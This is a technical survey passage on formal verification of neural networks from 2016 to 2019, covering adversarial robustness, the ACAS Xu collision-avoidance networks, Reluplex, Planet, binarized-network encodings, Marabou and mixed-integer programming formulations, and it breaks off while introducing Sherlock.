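# Methods for verifying neural networks proposed from 2016 to 2019, and what they left unsolved

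## What verifying a neural network means

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. The field is mature for conventional software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021), for example, describes an analyser that checks aircraft software of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms.

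The same tools do not work on neural networks, because a training procedure, not a programmer, produces a network's rules. The procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading the finished numbers. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers proposed the first methods that could prove properties of practical interest about such networks, mostly ones that classify images or steer aircraft, vehicles and robots.

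### Networks and properties

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers, with no loops and no memory of earlier inputs. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, z₀ stands for the input vector x, and layer i computes

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The value of the last layer is the output, y = f(x). Training sets the weights in the matrix Wᵢ and the offsets, or biases, in the vector bᵢ. The activation function σ usually acts on each entry separately, and in most of the networks that early verifiers handled it is the ReLU (rectified linear unit):

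ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Everything else in a layer is linear, so without ReLUs the whole network would reduce to one linear formula and proofs would be easy. Researchers call a ReLU unstable if the number it receives can be negative for some of the network inputs under study and positive for others. A verifier has to allow for both cases.

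A toy network makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The range of y is easy to find by hand. Where x1 ≥ |x2|, both ReLUs pass their inputs on, the x2 terms cancel, and y = 2·x1. Where x1 ≤ −|x2|, both ReLUs output zero, so y = 0. In the two remaining regions only one ReLU is active, and y = x1 + |x2|. Each expression stays within [0, 2] in its own region, and y reaches both 0 and 2, so the true range is [0, 2]. If the designer needs a guarantee that y ≤ 2.5, this range proves it. It is much harder to get a program to prove such a bound for a network with hundreds of ReLUs, where no human can sketch the regions.

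Nearly every property in this literature has the form of that guarantee:

if x ∈ X, then f(x) ∈ Y,

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. For the toy network, X is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and Y is every number up to 2.5. An output-range property asks for l ≤ f(x) ≤ h for every x in X. It holds exactly when the reachable set, R(X, f) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}, fits inside the interval [l, h].

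Local robustness is the version for classifiers. A classifier has one output score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Take an input x₀ that the network puts in class c. The network is locally robust at x₀, with perturbation radius ε, if

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c.

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change to any single entry, so every pixel of an image may shift by up to ε, independently of the others. Researchers favour this norm partly because it makes X a box, which linear constraints describe exactly. The property covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and a network can satisfy it while giving the wrong answer throughout that neighbourhood. To score a whole classifier, researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a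 stated ε.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the answer is unknown. When the property fails, a good verifier also supplies a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. In Liu and colleagues' survey, a verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a correct verdict rather than "unknown".

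The toy network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Both sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This reasoning is correct and takes little computation, but it ignores the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both reach 2 at once. The interval [0, 4] is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every value the network can produce and some that it cannot. Since 4 is larger than 2.5, the verifier has to return "unknown" for a property that is true, so this result is not evidence against the network.

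A complete verifier could instead check all four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, as in the calculation by hand. The number of combinations doubles with each unstable ReLU. With 300 unstable ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a practical complete verifier has to avoid checking most of them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some of its questions, although a user can settle more by waiting longer.

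### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

Much of the interest in proofs came from the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimization to look for the smallest change that would make it assign a particular wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard or impossible to see. One network classified a whole series of altered pictures as ostriches. Other networks, including some trained on different pictures, also misclassified many of the altered images, so the weakness was not specific to a single training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed that linear classifiers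 have it too, so it does not depend on depth. The problem has persisted through more than a decade of work on defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it for most networks of the type long standard in image recognition.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding these inputs. Szegedy and colleagues describe them as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. In one comparison, the network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after they added so much random noise that people could barely read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible, because a digit image of 784 pixels has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ neighbours that differ from it by at most one grey level per pixel, a number with 375 digits.

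An attack, meaning a program that searches for adversarial examples, is much better at finding them than random sampling, and finding one disproves robustness. But when an attack finds none, the user cannot tell whether none exists or the search missed one. Tjeng and colleagues recall that researchers repeatedly published defences that withstood existing attacks and were then defeated by new ones. Their own complete verifier also found more adversarial examples than a strong attack did on the same networks.

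### The test problems: an aircraft controller and two image collections

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft variant of a new family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) rate. The designers precomputed a table with a score for every advisory in each of 120 million discrete situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table still filled more than 2 GB after they had thinned it by a factor of 180. They wanted something under 120 MB that would run on older certified avionics hardware.

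So they trained a network to imitate the table. It needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as a table look-up. They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, so that only one has to run at a time. Each network takes the five remaining inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested their verifier on an early set of 45 such networks. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and five outputs, one score per advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

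The networks imitate the table closely but not exactly. The single large network disagreed with the table about the best advisory in 2.02% of the table's situations, or more than two million. In 10 million simulated encounters, however, the final version of the small networks was slightly safer than the table, with 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. Simulation could not prove the networks safe, and neither team thought it could. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that no number of them rules out a fault between the tested points.

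ACAS Xu attracted verification researchers because its inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can ask whether a network ever reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and straight ahead, and can express that question as a range for each input and a condition on the five output scores. Reluplex settled several questions of this kind, but such a proof covers only the network. Three years later, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that a proof that no collision can happen was still missing. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) then analysed the networks together with the moving aircraft and reached the conclusion in its title. The networks are still a reference point, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) cites the original results on them as a sign that the approach can work on real-world networks.

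The image problems came from machine learning. MNIST contains small grey pictures of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, each with 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 input numbers. Both were toy datasets by the standards of the field, but Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, judged that even MNIST was far from solved for adversarial robustness. Because nobody can write a formula for what makes a picture a seven, verification on these datasets nearly always meant checking local robustness around particular test images.

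### Before 2016

Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, date the first attempts to verify neural networks to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics, and treat a 2010 paper as the start of the work that led to later verifiers. In that paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of six joints. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 m of the centre. Verifying the network meant determining whether it could ever predict a position outside that range.

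Their neurons used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function that logical solvers could not handle exactly, so they covered its curve with boxes of width p. Because the sigmoid rises by at most p/4 over an interval of length p, boxes of a suitable height were certain to contain it. They then used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over, for example, real numbers can be satisfied, to search the boxed network for a violation. If the solver found one that the real network did not reproduce, their program reduced p and tried again.

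A network's average error carries little information about its worst case. This network had a typical error of 0.024 m, which is very good by the usual standard. Its predictions provably stay within ±0.575 m, but there are real counterexamples to a bound of ±0.55 m.

The method was also extremely slow for the size of the network. To prove a looser bound of ±0.65 m, the solver took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Two further studies, *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (2011) and *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012), tested the leading solvers of the time on such problems, and the earlier one concluded that the formulas were too hard for the solvers to be of much practical use. According to Urban and Miné, the largest networks in this line of work had 20 hidden neurons, while a single ACAS Xu network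 has 300.

### The gaps that a survey named in 2019

*Reaching Out Towards Fully Verified Autonomous Systems* (Sankaranarayanan, Dutta and Mover, 2019) is a short survey of the previous three years of work on verifying neural networks. It covers proofs about networks in isolation and proofs about networks that control a physical system, and it ends with four open problems.

The first problem the survey raised was specification. Verifying a network that interprets camera images for a car requires a formal property, but no one knew how to state formally which arrays of pixels are valid pictures of a road, and a small turn of the vehicle can change the image drastically. Researchers had mostly avoided this problem by proving robustness near selected training images, which leaves open what the network should do everywhere else. The second problem was scale. The survey estimated that state-of-the-art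 networks were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the best tools could handle. Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next and were then common in language processing, were a third problem because nearly all the available methods assumed a feedforward network.

The remaining item was run-time monitoring, a fallback for systems that nobody can verify before deployment. A monitor watches the system as it runs and, when a failure looks imminent, hands control to a simpler, verified controller. How to predict the failure was unsolved. The four items do not include rounding error, although Katz and colleagues had already conceded in 2017 that their verifier could not guarantee soundness because it used floating-point arithmetic.

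## Verification by logical constraint solving

Before 2017, general-purpose SMT solvers had handled networks of about 20 hidden neurons. Two specialised solvers that appeared that year, Reluplex and Planet, handled larger networks by exploiting the fact that the ReLU is piecewise linear. Both turn a question about a network into a logical formula and search for values that satisfy it.

### Turning a network into a formula

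A constraint solver takes a list of conditions on some variables. It either finds values that meet all of them or establishes that no such values exist. To use one as a verifier, an engineer writes down the network together with the opposite of the desired property. For the toy network introduced earlier and the property y ≤ 2.5, the conditions are:

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = x1 − x2

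h1 = ReLU(a1), h2 = ReLU(a2)

y = h1 + h2, y ≥ 2.5

Values that satisfy the whole list describe an input together with everything the network computes from it, so they amount to a counterexample. If the list is unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists and the property holds for every input in the square. (The exact opposite of y ≤ 2.5 is y > 2.5. Solvers of this type work more easily with ≥, and ruling out y ≥ 2.5 proves slightly more than necessary.)

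Apart from the two ReLU conditions, everything here is a linear equation or inequality. Linear programming, the standard technique for such systems, handles thousands of variables quickly. A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces:

(a ≥ 0 and h = a) or (a ≤ 0 and h = 0).

An ordinary SMT solver divides this work between two programs, an architecture called DPLL(T). A SAT solver, which handles formulas whose variables are only true or false, picks one side of every "or". A theory solver, here one for linear arithmetic, then checks whether the chosen sides are compatible. If they are not, the SAT solver picks a different combination. With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz and colleagues observed that solvers have to search too many of them in practice, so the plain encoding works only for very small networks.

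### Why the worst case is hard

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a better encoding is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also reduces to it. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

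The proof by Katz and colleagues starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "X1 or not X2 or X3", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The proof builds a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − x computes "not". A clause with the three entries q1, q2 and q3 becomes

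1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 0 if all three entries are 0 and exactly 1 otherwise, because the ReLU cuts off anything negative. The output neuron adds up the m clauses. It can reach m only if some choice satisfies all of them, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

A network accepts any real number between 0 and 1, including values such as 0.5 that are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to exclude such inputs. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a tiny ε, and the property requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = 0.5, for example, both terms are zero, which is allowed. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out the error and corrects it by requiring ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) to equal ½, which happens only when x is 0 or 1.

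Sälzer and Lange also corrected the part of the proof showing that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they didn't show that a suitable input has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Fixing these states reduces the problem to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

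In this version of the argument, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If their number stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time however large the rest of the network is. Otherwise, the problem remains NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and even when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

NP-completeness concerns only the worst instances of a problem. SAT is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely solve large formulas that arise in practice, and Reluplex was designed in the hope that the same would be true of verifying networks.

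### How Reluplex works

Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex") extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, even while some values are outside their bounds. It can change some variables, called non-basic, directly. It computes each remaining variable, called basic, from an equation in the non-basic ones.

An update changes one non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones. When a basic variable is outside its permitted range, the algorithm pivots, rearranging the equations so that this variable swaps places with a non-basic one, and then updates the variable directly. If no variable in the equation can move in the required direction, the constraints contradict each other and the algorithm returns "unsatisfiable".

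Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The linear equations do not link the two, and a separate list records which variables form a pair, so simplex can begin by ignoring the ReLUs. Once every variable is within its range, Reluplex looks for a pair that violates out = max(0, in) and changes either variable to fit the other. If this repair pushes another variable out of range, Reluplex runs more simplex steps before returning to repairs, and it repeats this cycle as needed.

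Their worked example is a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, p and q:

p_in = x, q_in = −x, y = p_out + q_out.

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. All values start at zero.

| Step | x | p_in | p_out | q_in | q_out | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, then p_out to match | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p_out should be ReLU(p_in) = 0 |
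| Raise p_in to repair the ReLU, then x to match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q_in should be −0.5 |
| Lower q_in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Each "to match" is a pivot followed by an update. The final row satisfies every condition, including both ReLUs, so x = 0.5 answers the query. Reluplex found this answer without splitting into cases on whether p or q was active, whereas the naive method would have set up four cases.

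Repairs can also repeat indefinitely, so Reluplex counts how many times it repairs each pair. After five repairs to the same pair, it splits the problem into two cases, in ≤ 0 and in ≥ 0, and solves each separately. The threshold of five came from experiment. Because the number of possible splits is finite, the procedure always terminates. With exact arithmetic, it is sound and complete.

A further technique, bound tightening, removes many ReLUs without a split. In the toy network with the condition y ≥ 2.5, neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2. Since they add up to y, each must be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on and y = 2·x1. But x1 is at most 1, so y is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. This proves the property without any splits, whereas the simple interval calculation earlier could only return "unknown".

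On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for tightening to fix all the others. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex also works out which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex undoes the last three at once without trying their alternatives.

### Results on the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on two ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple queries, each to determine whether one output score could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

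This comparison has two weaknesses. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison tested how well the programs find solutions but not how well they prove that none exist. The encoding for Gurobi also used one very large constant instead of realistic bounds on each ReLU's input, which gives an optimizer little information for narrowing its search.

The main experiment tested ten properties that matter to an aircraft designer. The times in the table are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex determined whether the property held.

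| Property | Networks | Outcome | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
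| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 | 116,697 |
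| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

For property 1, the 41 proofs took a total of 394,517 seconds, more than four and a half days. That is slow, but the 1.5 million splits are a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs possible in each network. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested, ranged from 21 to 69 across the properties, well below the 300 ReLUs in a network.

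The refutations were useful too. The counterexample to property 8 was an input where the network departed from the table it should approximate. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The violations of property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after a turn advisory even when the intruder is far away.

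Reluplex took much longer on larger input sets. Properties 3 and 4, which cover intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4° of straight ahead, took minutes per network. Property 7 covers every bearing, every heading and every distance up to 60,760 feet, and Reluplex never determined whether it held. Tests of local robustness on one of the networks showed the same pattern. Around one input, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for a radius of 0.1.

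Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs by checking whether two copies of a network always give similar outputs for similar inputs. This check doubles the number of ReLUs and covers more than a small region of inputs, and it worked only on small networks.

### Planet: a SAT solver in charge

Reluplex starts from concrete values and decides the state of a ReLU only when it has to. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, a verifier that assigns states first. A SAT solver assigns them to ReLUs one after another, and a linear program checks each partial assignment. For ReLUs without a state yet, the linear program uses a relaxation, a triangle that encloses the ReLU's graph. If this relaxed problem has no solution, every way of completing the assignment must fail, so Planet discards them all.

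Planet then looks for the smallest set of chosen states that makes the linear program infeasible. It lets the program violate each chosen state by some amount and minimizes the total violation. It then strictly enforces the most violated state and solves the program again, repeating this until no solution remains. The enforced states are incompatible regardless of the others, so the SAT solver records a clause that forbids the combination. Shorter clauses rule out more of the search, and a clause about three ReLUs rules out an eighth of all assignments.

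Planet also gets information from linear programs that have a solution. By choosing what to minimize, it can often infer that at least one undecided ReLU must be active, which gives the SAT solver another clause. After every new decision, it passes bounds through the network to find which other states follow, which takes much less computation than solving a linear program. Unlike Reluplex, Planet also supports max-pooling, an operation common in image networks that outputs the largest of several numbers.

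Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical on 500 queries about a small network that predicts collisions between two vehicles. When Ehlers gave them Planet's linear relaxation as extra constraints, both became much faster, and Gurobi slightly outpaced Planet in most cases. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from the relaxation rather than the SAT-style search. This also makes Reluplex's better results against Gurobi less conclusive.

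Ehlers then verified a digit classifier with 95.05% accuracy. The network has 48 pooling neurons, which each select one of 16 inputs, and 18 ReLUs, which are each either active or inactive, giving 2²¹⁰ combinations. For one picture of a 3, Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that changing each non-border pixel by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, Planet timed out after four hours.

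Other researchers compared Reluplex and Planet and found weaknesses in both. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Planet's relaxation is tighter than the one implicit in Reluplex. But an earlier version of that paper, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), noted that Planet had no rule for choosing which neuron to split on next and no quick search for a counterexample that could end the run early.

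### Networks with binary weights

In a binarized neural network, nearly all weights and all signals between layers are either +1 or −1. Engineers developed these networks to save memory and power on small devices. Verifying them involves no real numbers, so an ordinary SAT solver can handle the problem alone.

A binarized neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum. Each product is +1 if the input and weight agree and −1 if they differ. If three of a neuron's five inputs, counting its bias, agree with their weights, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the neuron outputs +1. The output therefore depends only on how the number of agreements compares with a threshold. Real-valued offsets and scaling factors can make the threshold fractional, but the sum is always a whole number, so the encoding can round the threshold without changing any result.

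Counting also has an exact translation into logic. Let lᵢ be true if input i agrees with its weight, and let r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i inputs agree. Then

r(i, j) is true exactly when r(i−1, j) is true, or both lᵢ and r(i−1, j−1) are true.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) used such counters to encode a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons and 95.7% accuracy. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. On 200 test images, with pixel changes of at most one grey level and a limit of five minutes per image, a SAT solver settled 180 cases and an integer-programming solver settled 130.

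On a harder set of digits with photographic backgrounds, the SAT solver proved robustness for 138 of 200 images at a radius of one grey level, 20 at three levels and 3 at five. At the two larger radii, it left almost half of the cases undecided, and most of the cases it settled showed that the network was not robust.

*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) treated the network as a digital circuit and used tools from chip design. With binary weights, many neurons in a layer have identical weights on some of their inputs, so the circuit can count the matches between those inputs and weights once and share the result. Finding the best way to share is NP-hard, so the team used a fast approximate method. Their largest network, for traffic signs, had 2,352 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They asked whether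 any input could score highly as two different signs at once.

Without sharing, the solver used up 250 GB of memory on this network. With sharing, it finished in under ten minutes, but in all four cases it found an input with the unwanted behaviour. The largest network proved to have no such input had layers of 500 neurons, and that proof took 31 minutes without sharing and 41 with it.

Verifying binarized networks is still NP-complete, and they are harder to train and usually somewhat less accurate. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) compared verification times on digit recognition and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, and concluded that the time saved in verification might justify the harder training. A less drastic option is to binarize only some layers. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying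 Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended an SMT-based verifier to such networks.

### Where solving breaks down, and what Marabou changed

The number of neurons in a network is a poor predictor of how long a solver will take. Queries close to the border between true and false are especially hard. Ehlers used Planet to search for an image that his network would score higher as a 2 than as any other digit by a given margin. Planet found one in about four minutes for a margin of 20 and in about 33 minutes for 30, and it proved in under five minutes that a margin of 50 was impossible. For a margin of 35, it found neither an image nor a proof in four hours. Cheng and colleagues suspected the same cause when their solver could not solve one traffic-sign query but could solve easier and stricter versions of it. The largest radius at which a network is robust lies exactly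 on such a border, so users trying to find it run into these hard queries.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appeared in 2019. It replaced Reluplex's external simplex program with its own and supported other piecewise-linear activation functions, including max-pooling. When a query took too long, it could split the input region into parts and solve them in parallel. It also used the network's layered structure to calculate bounds, whereas Reluplex had processed one equation at a time. On four processor cores, it was still generally slower on the ACAS Xu networks than ReluVal, a verifier built around such bounds. Its developers took this as a reason to add more bounds of this kind.

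The second major version of Marabou kept little of the original algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex's one-at-a-time repairs. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all ReLUs into a single cost and searches for values that bring the cost to zero, which give a genuine solution. If the search gets stuck, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the most influence on the cost. After every split, it also recalculates the bounds for the whole network.

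This version of Marabou supports more than ten kinds of non-linear function, including the sigmoid, and for some queries it can output a proof that a separate program checks. In 2023 it came second in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, and first among verifiers that run without a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues also describe its use on Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers, to check whether users could get a job done earlier by misstating its needs. Marabou proved that they could not for most of the job profiles examined, but found that they could for some.

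Clause learning, which Planet had borrowed from SAT solving, took longer to become established. *PICID* (2025) observes that most modern verifiers do not follow the DPLL(T) architecture, so little information passes between the logical search and the arithmetic. Its own verifier extracts new clauses from each proof that a combination of ReLU states is impossible. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses such clauses in later, narrower queries, where the same combinations remain impossible. NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines clause learning with bounds on the network's values, entered every regular-track benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

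## Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

Ehlers's experiments showed that Gurobi could match a specialized solver when given a good linear relaxation of the network. In 2017, several groups pursued this approach by writing verification as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and using commercial solvers for the search. An optimizer can also compute quantities that are awkward to get from a yes-or-no solver, such as the largest value an output can reach or the smallest change that fools a classifier.

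### A ReLU as four inequalities and a binary variable

Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u for every network input under study, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth has no effect, because z is never below l. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, the first requires z ≥ 0, and the third has no effect. The encoding is therefore exact, with a = 0 describing an inactive ReLU and a = 1 an active one.

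The quality of l and u matters because of how a MILP solver works. It begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For a given z, the two upper limits on y then combine into

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this line encloses the same triangle that Planet uses.

In the toy network, both ReLU inputs lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden neuron satisfies h ≤ 1 + z/2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2 + x1, because the x2 terms cancel, and the relaxed maximum is 3. With the looser bounds −10,000 and 10,000, the same calculation gives 10,001. Requiring every a to be 0 or 1 gives the true maximum of 2 with either set of bounds, but a starting value of 10,001 gives the solver almost no help in deciding which cases to skip.

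Good bounds also make some binary variables unnecessary. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and the encoding needs only y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and the encoding needs only y = 0. The solver never has to split on these stable ReLUs.

### Early encodings

The simplest version used a single large constant M in place of both u and −l throughout the network. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, applied it to a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They asked whether the network always clearly prefers pushing right when the cart is near the left end of its track. Gurobi proved this for a narrow range of speeds and pole angles. For a wider range, it took less than a second to find a state in which the controller pushes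 the wrong way.

Run times varied a great deal even on one network. For a controller with 232 hidden neurons that swings up a two-link arm, one demanding query with 173 binary variables took 3 seconds, and another with 192 took 47 seconds.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave each neuron its own constant, which they computed by passing intervals through the network, and dropped the binary variables of stable ReLUs. They also defined a measure of robustness for the whole classifier rather than for the surroundings of one image. For a class m, it is the smallest total change to an input that makes at least two other classes as probable as m, taken over all inputs to which the network gives m a probability at least α times that of any other class.

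A MILP cannot contain the exponential formula that produces class probabilities. But it can require one probability to be at least α times another, because this is equivalent to the linear condition that the first raw score exceeds the second by at least ln α. With this substitution, Cheng and colleagues found exact answers for networks with 15 hidden neurons in under two seconds. For one highway-driving network with 70 hidden neurons, the solver needed 37 minutes even with 360-fold parallel computation. They sometimes had to set α high, which limits the guarantee to inputs that the network classifies very confidently.

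In their tests of local robustness on digit classifiers with 100 or 200 hidden neurons, interval bounds alone sped up one query from 478 to 187 seconds but slowed another from 517 to 764. It worked better to compute each neuron's bounds with a small MILP covering only the two layers before it, and to split on neurons in early layers first. This settled five queries that had otherwise reached the one-hour limit, four of them in about two minutes or less. On easy queries the preparation only added time, and one went from 0.3 to 152 seconds.

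Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, kept separate values for l and u, as in the four inequalities above. This can make the relaxation much tighter. For a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 20, a single constant has to be 20 on both sides, so the relaxation allows y up to 10 at z = 0. With separate bounds, it allows y only up to 20/21, or about 0.95, at z = 0.

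### Sherlock: climbing first, then proving

To calculate a network's maximum output, a MILP solver has to find a good input and prove that no better one exists. Finding a good input is usually much easier than the proof, and ordinary gradient methods do it well. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sherlock, a tool that separates the two tasks to calculate the output range of a network with a single output.

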